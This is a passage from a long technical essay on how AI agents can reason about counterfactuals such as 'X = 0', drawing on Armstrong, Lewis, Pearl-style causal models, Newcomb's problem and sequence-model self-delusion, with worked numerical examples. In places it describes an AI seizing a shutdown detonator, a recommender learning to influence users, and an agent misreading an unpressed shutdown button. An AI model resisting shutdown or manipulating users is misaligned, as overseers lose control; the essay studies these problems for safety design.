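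Armstrong says that such arrows can often point either way, because most laws of physics are reversible in time. That argument seems hasty, because whether the brawl was an initiation is an ordinary fact, which a witness could settle by saying when RM joined. But an agent that has only learned that membership and brawling go together can't tell which model is right, and the two give different answers about whether RM is still in the gang.

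The *evidential* counterfactual conditions on X = 0. The juror cuts no links and keeps all the observations, so both the causes and the effects of the brawl must now be consistent with X = 0. The conspiracy remains, and even in the version where membership came first, something must explain why a man who wasn't in the brawl has the tattoo. Armstrong suggests a mad tattooist who tattoos people in their sleep. If such strange things are happening, perhaps RM is innocent of the murder too. Armstrong had used this kind of counterfactual in earlier work on rewarding agents for what would have happened, and he traces the main problems there to the same cause.

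To find the *closest world*, the juror stops trying to fit the observations and changes the world as little as possible to get one that makes sense. In the simplest such world, the journalist and judge never made their remarks and RM has no tattoo. The juror knows this world is not the real one, but conspirators and mad tattooists remain as unlikely in it as they were before the trial. However, "as little as possible" is difficult to define.

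This method is harder to apply when the juror knows a lot about the brawl. If the juror is an old friend of RM who watched him plan it, saw it happen and has the videos, removing the brawl would mean removing years of the juror's life. Armstrong compares this juror to a palaeontologist who has to assume that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. Most people can assume this easily, but it conflicts with almost everything a palaeontologist knows after a career studying fossils that point to 66 million.

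His fourth kind, the *closest model*, is meant for such cases. The friend reasons as an ordinary juror would about an ordinary defendant, using a model in which a brawl merely reflects badly on someone's character and is therefore easy to ignore. Which model is closest depends on why someone asked the question. If a television commentator gave the figure of 55 million years, the palaeontologist may only have to imagine that this commentator is usually accurate, and can ignore the fossils. If the question is about a conspiracy of palaeontologists to hide the true date, the palaeontologist should set aside what they know about their colleagues. Armstrong concludes that the purpose of the supposition can matter more than its content.

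A commenter welcomed the overview but thought that most of the difficulty was in this last step, because nobody has said how a program would find the common-sense model. That criticism is fair. The closest model leads to the most sensible verdict of the four largely because a person has already worked out what the judge wanted.

Another commenter proposed a more mechanical approach: an AI could create a sub-agent and give it only a "white list" of permitted observations, which a human juror can't do. This treats the zero as missing information. The judge's statement contains two different instructions. To *disregard* the remark is to return to whatever one believed before hearing it, which would be 10% if one man in ten in RM's position had been in the brawl. Acting *as if* RM was not involved means setting that probability to zero. A white list can achieve only the first of these. It must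 also leave out the tattoo, or the sub-agent will work out from it what the journalist was not supposed to say. The AI that was forbidden to condition on the president's death had the same problem with news reports.

### Variables that cannot change alone

The link between belonging to the gang and taking part in the brawl may be logical rather than causal. If taking part makes someone a member, then "a member who took no part" describes no possible world. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) gives a simpler example, in which Martha can fail to say "hello" or can say it loudly, but no intervention can make her do both. It recommends choosing variables whose values have no logical relation to one another. A careful person building a model can do this, but an agent that learns its own variables may well end up with several that describe the same thing.

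*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) keeps variables such as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature in the same model and adds a list of the combinations of values that can occur. The result of an intervention must then satisfy both the causal equations and these constraints. In one example, the temperature is 35 °C (95 °F), and a patient will suffer heatstroke at 40 °C or more. If the Celsius variable is set to 40, the constraint sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104, because that variable has no causal equation of its own, and the patient suffers heatstroke.

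Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 does not work. The causal equation still holds the Celsius variable at 35, and no state of the world has both values. With no solution left, every claim about what would happen in all solutions is trivially true. An agent could "prove" that the patient would suffer heatstroke and also that the patient would not. (Zero has an extra trap here, because 0 °F is about −18 °C, so setting a temperature "to zero" means little until someone names the scale.)

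To fix this, Beckers and colleagues introduce an operation that *disconnects* a variable from its causal equation, so that only the constraints limit its value. Disconnecting the Celsius variable lets it rise to 40 when the Fahrenheit variable rises to 104. This is equivalent to trying every value the disconnected variable could have and keeping those that fit the constraints.

The designer still has to choose what to disconnect. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of LDL, which clogs arteries; HDL, which helps clear them; and VLDL, which contributes to harmful fats in the blood. Suppose a patient has 130 of LDL, 50 of HDL and 20 of VLDL, for a total of 200, and the total is set to 180. Lowering only LDL, to 110, would help the arteries, while lowering only HDL, to 30, would harm them. If all three can change, the intervention is ambiguous, because any three amounts that add up to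 180 satisfy it. Setting the total to 0 removes the ambiguity, but only by forcing all three amounts to 0, since none can be negative.

The same choice arises with a point on a plane, which one can describe by its horizontal and vertical coordinates or by its distance and direction from the origin. Beckers and colleagues keep their point off the axes, but the same idea applies when a coordinate is set to zero. If a point at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the origin, has its horizontal coordinate set to 0, its new position depends on what else is preserved. Keeping its height gives (0, 4), keeping its distance gives (0, 5), and moving it straight towards the origin gives (0, 0).

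If the link between gang membership and the brawl is definitional, the juror must disconnect membership from whatever else determines it, so that removing RM from the brawl also removes him from the gang. His tattoo is only an effect of membership, so it can logically remain, but then the juror again needs the mad tattooist to explain it. If the link is causal, RM can be the one member who stayed at home that night.

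Some facts could not have been different. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a reward that depends on whether 100 successive digits of π, starting after the 10¹⁰⁰th, are all 0. No earlier event caused those digits, and no intervention could change them. The commenter guessed that such cases are related to the closest non-expert model, presumably because we can still imagine someone who doesn't know the digits.

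### Closest worlds and small miracles

Armstrong's closest world requires a measure of the distance between worlds, which he left for another time. Philosophers have debated such measures for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces much of the debate to a puzzle Nelson Goodman published in 1947. If I had struck a certain dry match, it seems that it would have lit. This assumes that there is oxygen in the room and not much wind. But we can't assume every actual fact logically compatible with my striking the match, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Goodman considered keeping only the facts that would still hold if I struck it, but that explains one counterfactual using others.

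Adding a detail to the supposition can also reverse the answer. If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race, but if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would not have. A further detail, such as much slower opponents, could reverse the answer again. So an agent that behaves well when it supposes X = 0 may not do so when it supposes X = 0 and one more change.

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis develops an analysis he first gave in 1973. "If A were so, C would be so" is true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to ours, overall, than any world where A holds and C does not. It must be a world in which we can sensibly consider A. Lewis left "similar" vague on purpose, because people use counterfactuals in different ways. For example, someone might say that if Caesar had commanded in Korea, he would have used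 the atom bomb, and someone else might say that he would have used catapults. Either claim can be right in some conversation, but nobody should assert both at once.

The philosopher Kit Fine raised an objection that shows how much depends on how similarity is measured. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button in his last days in office, there would surely have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fails looks far more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's definition seems to imply that there would have been no war.

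Lewis answered by comparing four worlds in which Nixon presses a button connected to a faultless automatic system. He assumed the laws of nature are deterministic, so the state of the world at one time fixes everything before and after it.

- *The small miracle.* History matches ours until shortly before the press, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to our laws of nature. He presses the button and the war follows.
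- *No miracle.* Our laws hold throughout. Then the past must differ all the way back, because our own past would have led to our own present.
- *Two small miracles.* Nixon presses the button and the signal vanishes. There is no war, but his fingerprints are on the button, the click is on tape and his gin bottle is emptier.
- *The cover-up.* A vast set of miracles stops the missiles and also removes every fingerprint, memory and stray light wave, after which the world is exactly like ours again.

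To get the ordinary answer, we have to count the world with a single small miracle as closest. Lewis therefore ranked the criteria for closeness: first, avoid large and varied violations of the laws; second, maximize the region that matches the actual world perfectly; third, avoid small, local violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, even in matters as important as nuclear war. The ranking includes no rule about the direction of time. The past stays fixed because a small miracle can make two histories diverge, but it takes an enormous one to make them converge again.

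Lewis's closest world for the juror differs from Armstrong's. Suppose RM already had his tattoo before the fight. In Lewis's closest world, a tiny miracle keeps RM at home that evening, so he is not convicted and the journalist has nothing to reveal. Everything before that evening is unchanged, so RM is still in the gang and still has the tattoo. In Armstrong's closest world, RM is not in the gang and has no tattoo. Lewis and Armstrong would agree that the conspiracy is absurd, but a juror who follows Lewis has a reason to distrust RM that a juror who follows Armstrong lacks.

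An AI designer might not want Lewis's ranking, which he chose to reproduce the judgments people ordinarily make. For an oracle whose answer nobody reads, it selects the world where traders have lost their forecasts and react to the loss. A designer who wants a forecast for normal conditions might prefer something like the vanishing signal, where nobody reads the answer and everything else goes on much as usual. Lewis expected the right measure of similarity to vary with context, so he would not object in principle. But the designer would have to write that measure down, and could easily write one under which an agent assumes that any dangerous action would have no effect. The measure also needs natural categories because, as Lewis observed, two gemstones are no more alike for both being grue. Armstrong found such categories hard to define.

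### Changing the past instead

Cian Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) illustrates a problem with the small miracle using the example of a blink. If you had blinked once more than you did while reading the last sentence, the distant past and the laws of nature would presumably have been the same. But if determinism is true, that past and those laws together entail that you did not blink that extra time. Everything they entail would also still have held, so if you had blinked the extra time, you would not have done so.

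Some assumption has to be given up. Lewis lets a law fail, while Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ, even in ordinary conversations. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) wants to keep both the laws and the initial conditions, at least when we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice. By Dorr's argument, Gallow must then deny that everything the laws and initial conditions together entail would also have held. According to the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Gallow's equations also require distinct variables, so that every combination of values is possible, which would exclude Martha's loud hello. In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, Adam Elga objects on technical grounds that, for many ordinary irreversible processes, Lewis's ranking fails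 to produce the asymmetry in which later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse.

An agent that uses Pearl's causal models faces the same choice, whatever it believes about determinism. Pearl's method changes an equation and keeps the background conditions, while *backtracking* keeps the equations and changes the background conditions.

Lewis knew that people sometimes backtrack. In an example he borrowed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. So if he asked, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepted this reasoning in the right context but thought that people soon return to the usual kind. He agreed with a warning that unlimited backtracking would make counterfactuals useless, because we know far too little about the different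 past each one would require.

Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Sander Beckers turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. In one of their examples, a court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. The question is what would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot. Under an intervention, his rifle jams or he disobeys, but the other rifleman still shoots and the prisoner dies. Under backtracking, he could have held his fire only if the captain gave no signal, which means that the court gave no order. The other rifleman therefore doesn't shoot either, and the prisoner lives.

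The method needs a rule for how readily the background may change. If u stands for the actual background conditions and u* for the alternative ones, one family of rules makes the probability of u* proportional to

P(u\*)^α × e^(−β d(u\*, u))

where d is a distance between the two, β says how much closeness matters and α how much it matters that u* was probable in the first place.

The agent has received a stop signal, X = 1, and we ask how likely it is that the human would have wanted a stop had X been 0. The answer can depend on which alternative world we mean. X could have been 0 because the human was content and the line worked, or because the human wanted a stop and the line was faulty.

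| Rule for changing the background | Probability that the human wants a stop |
|---|---|
| Changing the fault is much easier than changing the wish (α = 0) | 92% |
| Changing either counts the same (α = 0) | 50% |
| Only prior probability matters (α = 1, β = 0) | 0.1% |

The 92% matches the structural counterfactual and the 0.1% conditioning. Backtracking results can therefore span almost the whole range found in the first calculation, and the designer's choice of rule determines the agent's answer within it.

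Backtracking sometimes gives no answer because, if the equations make one variable an exact copy of another, no background condition can make them differ. For example, backtracking cannot handle the supposition that the captain signalled and the first rifleman did not shoot. An intervention can always produce such a case in a model without constraints. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* sketches a method that combines the two by giving each variable an extra switch, which determines whether the variable follows its usual equation or takes a forced value. The designer decides how easily each switch can change.

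Backtracking also has an advantage over the causal version that bears on Armstrong's complaint about arrows. Its answers depend only on how the background determines the variables, not on which variables cause which. In one model membership may cause the brawl, in a second the brawl may cause membership, and in a third something else may cause both. If all three give the same values for every background, they give the same backtracking answers. But an agent choosing what to do needs the causal information, because it has to know whether keeping RM away from the brawl would keep him out of the gang.

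In the research that von Kügelgen and his co-authors review, people use both kinds of reasoning. They are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event, and most don't when asked about its effects. One philosopher of history holds that historians backtrack too, since they look for a plausible way in which things could have turned out differently. Someone who gives an AI instructions in ordinary language may have either kind in mind. Dorr quotes an example in which someone looks out of a tenth-floor window and thinks, "If I had jumped, I would have been killed." The same person could reason that they would have jumped only if somebody had put up a safety net. An agent told to suppose that nobody pressed its shutdown button could backtrack in the same way and infer that the humans were happy with it.

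That inference is useful for diagnosing what must have gone differently, as with the greenhouse's missing frost. It also keeps the agent within the laws it has learned, which helps if those laws are unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. But for the unread message and the unpressed button, designers want to leave the causes unchanged, so an intervention or a small miracle is the better starting point. In either case, the agent should use its observations as evidence about the actual world and not force them into the alternative one, or it will start to invent conspiracies to explain them.

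| Version | Causes of X | Laws or links | The agent's observations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, as Armstrong uses it | No change because of X = 0 | Links into X go, the rest stay | All carried over | Conspiracies to explain leftover effects |
| Evidential | Change to fit X = 0 | All stay | All carried over | Conspiracies and mad tattooists |
| Closest world, as Armstrong uses it | Change if that makes the world simpler | All stay | Awkward ones dropped | No measure of distance |
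| Closest model | As a non-expert would see them | A more generic model | Expert knowledge dropped | Someone must know the purpose |
| Lewis's small miracle | Stay until shortly before X | One small breach | Past facts stay, later ones may change | A law fails, and the ranking may not suit the task |
| Backtracking | Change | All stay | Evidence about the actual world only | Many answers, or none |
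| Missing information | Stay | All stay | Only permitted ones | Other evidence gives the fact away |

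## Modelling an agent that reasons about alternatives itself

After a designer decides which alternative world X = 0 stands for, the next step is to predict what happens in it. Equations fitted to past behaviour are usually good enough for heaters and rifles, but they are much less reliable for people and other AI systems, which may behave differently because they know about the change.

In the stop-signal example, clamping the signal to 0 gave a 9% chance of losing power, because a human who wanted a stop then pulled the plug nine times out of ten. That figure assumes the human doesn't know about the clamp. A human who knew beforehand that the signal wouldn't work might pull the plug every time they wanted a stop, which would raise the chance to 10%, or might never switch the machine on. The clamp is the same in each case, but the human has a different *policy*, a rule for choosing an action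 given the available information.

### The mouse and the cheese

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats this kind of adaptation as the defining feature of an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

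Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the ground, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips into the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

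0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. So it chooses right.

Let X = 1 if the cheese is on the right, as it usually is, and X = 0 if it is on the left. A researcher who has watched many runs might build an ordinary causal model in which the mouse's choice and the ice determine where the mouse ends up, and its position and X determine whether it eats. The model has no arrow from X to the choice, because the mouse can't see the cheese before it moves. Under do(X = 0), the model predicts that the mouse will still choose right and will eat only when it slips, which is 25% of the time. That is correct if somebody moves the cheese secretly, but a mouse that knows the cheese will be on the left chooses left and eats 75% of the time.

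| Change | Mouse does not know | Mouse knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| None | right, 70% | right, 70% |
| Cheese always on the left, do(X = 0) | right, 25% | left, 75% |
| Cheese on the left with probability 0.9 | right, 30% | left, 70% |
| Mouse slips with probability 0.75 | right, 30% | left, 70% |
| Both of the last two changes | right, 70% | right, 70% |

In the last row, the two changes cancel out. A mouse that knew about only one of them would choose left and eat 30% of the time, so it would do worse than a mouse that knew about neither.

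Kenton and his co-authors repair the causal model by adding a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the mouse's position is the probability of slipping, the one for finding food is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the one for the mouse's choice is its policy. Arrows can run between mechanism variables, and here they run from these two probabilities to the policy, which the ordinary model didn't show.

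A *post-policy* intervention changes an ordinary variable after the agent has settled on its policy, so the agent can't adapt. A *pre-policy* intervention changes a mechanism variable, and the agent takes the change into account when it chooses its policy. The terms come from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which points out that the difference lies in what the agents know when they decide, not in the order of events. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to agents who each know about only some of the interventions, like the mouse that knew only about the ice.

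For a system that learns, whether an intervention is pre-policy or post-policy depends on whether the system can adapt to it. Suppose the mouse runs the course repeatedly and learns only from earlier runs. Moving the cheese in every run is a pre-policy intervention, because the mouse will eventually adapt. Moving it in a single run, after the mouse has stopped learning, is a post-policy intervention. Designers who hold X at 0 throughout training will therefore get a policy adapted to X = 0. If they instead set X to 0 once, after training, they will see how the existing policy behaves in a situation it wasn't trained for. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, most trained policies are not agents, because they no longer adapt. The agent is the policy together with its training process, just as a thermostat counts as an agent only together with the engineers who would have built it differently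 for a different heater.

The extra arrows can reveal a flaw in a safety argument. An earlier proposal tries to stop a content recommender from pushing its users towards extreme views by rewarding it for *predicted* clicks, calculated from a model of the user's original opinions. In an ordinary diagram, the user's later opinions have no effect on the reward, so the recommender seems to have no reason to change them. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers fitted the user model to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model, and therefore the reward and the policy. The recommender would then be adapting to how people can be influenced, which the proposal was meant to prevent. A user model obtained another way might avoid this, but the ordinary diagram is the same in both cases.

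*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. A model of the mouse's situation can have the same causal structure but no variables labelled as mechanisms, and the procedure in *Discovering Agents* then finds no agent. This is a serious problem for a method of discovering agents, but it matters less to a researcher who already knows that the mouse has a policy and only wants to predict it. An AI that learns its own world model, however, would have to find out for itself which parts of the world will adapt.

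### When the other side adapts too

With two agents, each policy depends on the other. Hammond and colleagues use a job market as their example. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard-working person and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

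In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone. This game has three kinds:

| Worker | Hiring system | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never goes to university | Hires everyone without a degree, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires every graduate, and 80% of the rest | 4 |
| Always goes | Hires every graduate, and at most 60% of the rest | 3.5 |

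Suppose a lottery decides who goes to university, giving everyone a chance of one half. If the firm knows about the lottery before it sets up its hiring system, it will realise that it can no longer learn anything about the worker from a degree, so its best policy is to hire everyone. The worker's average payoff is then 5 minus half the average cost of university, or 4.25. If the firm doesn't know, the hiring system keeps its old policy, and the worker gets 3.75 in the second equilibrium, between 1.75 and 3.25 in the third, and between 1.75 and 4.25 in the first.

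So the same intervention gives one answer if the firm knows about it and a range of answers if it doesn't. The range arises in the first equilibrium because nobody goes to university there, so nothing determines how the hiring system would treat a graduate. The worker's payoff there is 5 however the system would treat graduates. But once the lottery produces graduates, the system's treatment of them affects half of all applicants.

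The third equilibrium depends even more on a case that never arises. Everyone goes to university because the hiring system would reject at least 40% of applicants without a degree, but no such applicant ever appears. If the system would hire them all, a lazy worker could skip university and still get a job. A researcher who looked only at the records would see graduates getting jobs but would have no data on why they went to university.

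### The kidnapper and the parents

In the discussion of *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, a forum post about what makes a causal model right or wrong, one participant called counterfactuals "a tempting but misguided idea". The participant argued that people can't change the past, so they should ask only what will happen if they do one thing or another in a similar situation.

The reply gave an example in which a kidnapper takes a child and threatens to shoot the child unless the parents pay a ransom. The parents are going to pay, but to decide this they need beliefs about what would happen if they didn't. Before taking the child, the kidnapper also had to consider what would happen if he did and if he didn't.

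Let X = 1 if the parents pay the ransom and X = 0 if they refuse. The numbers in this example are invented. The parents assign a loss of 10 to paying the ransom and a loss of 1,000 to the child's death. They believe that the child will die with probability 0.05 if they pay and 0.5 if they refuse. Their expected loss is 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60 if they pay and 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 if they refuse, so they pay.

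Suppose an engineer decides that the belief about X = 0 is useless, because X = 0 never happens, and replaces it with the figure for X = 1. Refusing now costs 50 and paying still costs 60, so the parents refuse. A kidnapper who foresees this leaves the child alone because he has nothing to gain. The edit therefore prevents both the kidnapping and the payment, even though it changed only a belief about an event that wasn't going to occur.

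The critic answered that paying and refusing are both possible futures, so neither is a counterfactual. The other side replied that the parents and the kidnapper are made of atoms and, for the purpose of the argument, deterministic, so only one option will happen and the rest are counterfactual, whether or not the parents know it yet. Much of this dispute is about the word "counterfactual". Both sides can agree that the parents' choice depends on what they expect from an option they won't take, and that is enough to defeat the engineer.

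Another participant raised a puzzle about a politician who chooses a platform because of the votes it will bring. The votes come later, so a future event seems to cause a past one. Mechanism variables resolve the puzzle because the politician's policy depends on *how voters respond* to platforms, which is a mechanism, and not on the votes themselves. Stuffing the ballot boxes on election night would not change the campaign, but a change in voters' tastes a year earlier would, if the politician heard of it.

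### The agent's own action

The parents don't yet know what they will do, but an agent that can examine itself closely may know its own choice in advance. It is then much harder for the agent to ask what would happen if it did something else.

Traditional theories of rational choice avoid this by placing the agent outside its environment. They treat the environment as a function from actions to outcomes, so the agent can try every action and compare the results. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) informally surveys the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. Such an agent has no function to try its actions on, and has to reason about itself as a physical system that will take only one of them.

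The standard toy case is the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and everything about its surroundings. The program searches for proofs of what the agent would get from each bill. If it proves that the five brings more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. This looks foolproof, but the agent can end up with the five:

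1. Let S be the sentence "If I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get 0 dollars."
2. In ordinary logic, a sentence of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
3. If the search turns up a proof of S, the program takes the five.
4. S is then true. The agent does get 5 dollars, and the second half holds because the agent doesn't take the ten.
5. The agent can read its own program, so it can prove what steps 3 and 4 describe: if S has a proof, then S is true.
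6. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and if the agent finds it first, it takes the five.

The agent has made no logical error, since S is true. But S is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, so S gives the agent no information about what the ten is worth.

Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem by itself. Let X = 1 if the agent takes the five and X = 0 if it takes the ten. To evaluate the ten by conditioning, the agent has to divide by P(X = 0), which is zero if it is certain that it will take the five. The same division by zero can occur when designers give an agent a false belief by setting a prior to zero, but here the agent's belief about its own action is true.

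An obvious remedy is to make the agent take a random action now and then, so that no action has probability zero. Conditioning then gives the ten a value, but it may be a bad one. Suppose the agent takes the ten deliberately once in a million trials, as an experiment. Once in 100,000 trials, a fault makes its arm grab the ten and tear it up, which leaves the agent with nothing. Given that it takes the ten, a fault is ten times as likely as an experiment, so the average gain is 10 × 1/11, or about 91 cents. The agent prefers the five. Because it prefers the five, it takes the ten almost only by accident, and so the ten goes on looking bad. (The random actions also have to include the dangerous ones, which is a strange thing to require of a safe machine.)

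Intervention avoids this problem. Under do(X = 0), the probability of a fault stays at one in 100,000 and the ten is worth almost exactly 10 dollars. But intervention needs a labelled variable for the agent's action, which a learned world model may lack. Intervention also has a consequence that not everyone accepts.

### Soares's objection and Newcomb's problem

An agent that could tell its experiments from its faults could also avoid the trap by conditioning only on the experiments. This resembles Armstrong's suggestion of tying a counterfactual to a random event X that the agent can't influence and that rarely equals 0. Soares objected that an agent that chooses its actions conditional on X = 0 is simply following *causal decision theory*, which evaluates each action as an intervention. Christiano agreed, and said he had already posted an implementation of causal decision theory built on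 this idea. The method works because the random event breaks the connection between the action and whatever usually accompanies it, as random assignment does in a clinical trial.

Soares's example was *Newcomb's problem*. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is closed, and the predictor has put $1 million in it if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Let X = 1 if the prediction is correct, with probability 0.999, and X = 0 if the prediction has nothing to do with what you choose. Suppose that when X = 0 the closed box is full half the time. The average winnings are then:

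| Worlds the agent considers | Takes only the closed box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with X = 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| All of them | $999,500 | $1,500 |

An agent that considers only X = 0 takes both boxes, no matter how often the closed box is full, because the extra $1,000 is always there. In the actual world it nearly always gets $1,000. Defenders of causal decision theory think taking both boxes is right, because the money is already either in the box or not when the agent chooses. Soares regarded the result as a big problem for the proposal. Even someone who favours taking both boxes might not want to settle the question with a device introduced for a different purpose.

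Armstrong first said that he couldn't see the connection. He had been thinking of an AI that accepts correction only if somebody presses a button *and* X = 1, so the counterfactual is just X = 0. He eventually answered that he meant only outside events, which is fair for a button. But the agent still has to choose its actions, and if it evaluates them only in worlds where X = 0, it will also leave out any connection that X = 0 breaks when it chooses. Armstrong's proposal is therefore safest when X affects the button and nothing else that responds to the agent's likely actions.

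Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares proposed an alternative, *functional decision theory*. An agent that follows it supposes that its decision procedure has a different output, which would also change what a good predictor had predicted. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this asks the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, since a given procedure can't have any output but its own. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, which they list as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz suggests supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses this". That claim could be true or false, which would make the probabilities easier to define. An agent that is certain which theory it follows would have to give up that certainty while it deliberates, but Schwarz can't see why that should matter.

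### Sequence models that believe their own outputs

An agent can also misinterpret its own actions after taking them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, the assistant agrees, and when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. The assistant guessed what was on the menu and then treated its guess as information about the menu.

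Their worked example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. Each box holds the prize half the time. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model then learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

The model works well as a predictor. It gives each box a probability of one half, and when the expert opens box 1, it correctly raises the probability that the prize is there to one. When the model has to choose a box itself, it still has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it then conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability one to the prize being in whichever box it picked, although the real chance is one half.

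The error can also compound. Suppose the expert is right only 90% of the time, and the model names a box several times before anyone opens one. After naming box 1 once, the model assigns a 90% probability to the prize being there, so it names box 1 again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Naming box 1 a second time raises the probability it assigns to the prize being there to 98.8%, and a third time raises it to 99.9%, although the model has received no information about the boxes.

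The location of the prize is a common cause in the records. It determined both what the expert chose and what the expert found. When the model chooses without knowing the location, its choice has no such cause. The remedy is to treat everything the model produces as an intervention and everything that comes from outside as an observation. If Θ is the location of the prize and A is the model's choice, then

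P(Θ | A) = 1 for the chosen box, but P(Θ | do(A)) = 1/2

With the second formula, only what the model finds inside the boxes can change its beliefs about them, not its own choice. To choose its next action, it can draw a location at random according to its current beliefs and do what the expert would have done if told that location. This established method, called Thompson sampling, converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions. Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain. It sends a copy of each motor command to the senses to distinguish the body's own movements from outside events, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

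The remedy requires causal knowledge that the records don't contain. If choosing a box *put* the prize in it, the records would look exactly the same, and the model's certainty after choosing would be justified. Armstrong raised a similar problem with the juror, who couldn't tell whether gang membership led to the brawl or the other way round. *Shaking the foundations* proposes training the model to treat observations and actions differently. The model learns to predict observations from what actually came next, but learns actions from what an expert would have done in its place. This requires an expert, or a simulation of one, who can say what they would have done.

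Some systems don't have this problem. If the model's observations show where the prize is, or allow it to be inferred, the model's choice adds no information and both formulas give the same result. Ortega and his co-authors expect this to be true in many practical domains. Conventional reinforcement learning systems also avoid the problem, because their designers don't treat the agent's action as a random variable that could carry information about the world.

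The delusion does return when somebody conditions a sequence model on success in order to get a successful outcome. Suppose a gamble wins 10 dollars in one case out of ten and loses 10 dollars otherwise, and an expert who knows the outcome in advance gambles only when it will win. In the records, everyone who won 10 dollars had gambled. A model told to continue a record that ends in a win will therefore gamble every time, and lose 8 dollars on average. Choosing the goal was also an action, so it gave no evidence about whether this gamble would pay.

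The prize problem and Newcomb's problem have nearly the same causal diagram, in which a hidden factor influences both the choice and what is in the box. In the records that factor is the location of the prize, and in Newcomb's problem it is the agent's own disposition, which the predictor has read. The location never influenced the model's own choice, so an intervention removes no real link. In Newcomb's problem an intervention does remove a real link, because the disposition influences the agent's choice even at the moment of choosing. Supporters and critics of causal decision theory disagree about whether an agent should ignore that link when it decides.

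## Acting as if the variable were zero while believing the truth

An agent's choices depend on both its probabilities and its utilities, whichever decision theory it follows. A designer who wants the agent to act as if X = 0 can therefore change its utilities and leave its probabilities alone.

The idea predates the thought experiment about the president. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would seize the detonator before doing anything else. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful betrayal, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plans. Armstrong wanted to produce this attitude with a simple change to the AI's utility function that people could make without understanding the rest of it.

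### Exchanging probabilities for utilities

In *Utility vs probability*, Armstrong derived the exchange for an agent that chooses between two actions, α and ω, and cannot affect X. Let D₀ be the amount by which α beats ω if X = 0, and D₁ the amount by which it beats ω if X = 1. The agent prefers α if

P(X = 0) D₀ + P(X = 1) D₁ > 0

Suppose P(X = 0) = 0.3, D₀ = 3 and D₁ = −2. The sum is 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, so the agent chooses ω. Its designers want it to act as if the odds of X = 0 were twice as high, 6 to 7 instead of 3 to 7. With those odds, the probabilities would be 6/13 and 7/13, the sum would be 4/13, and the agent would choose α.

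The designers can get the same choice by doubling every utility in the worlds where X = 0 and leaving the odds at 3 to 7. The sum is then 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4, which is 1.3 times 4/13. The factor is 1.3 for every pair of actions, so the two agents always agree on which action is better.

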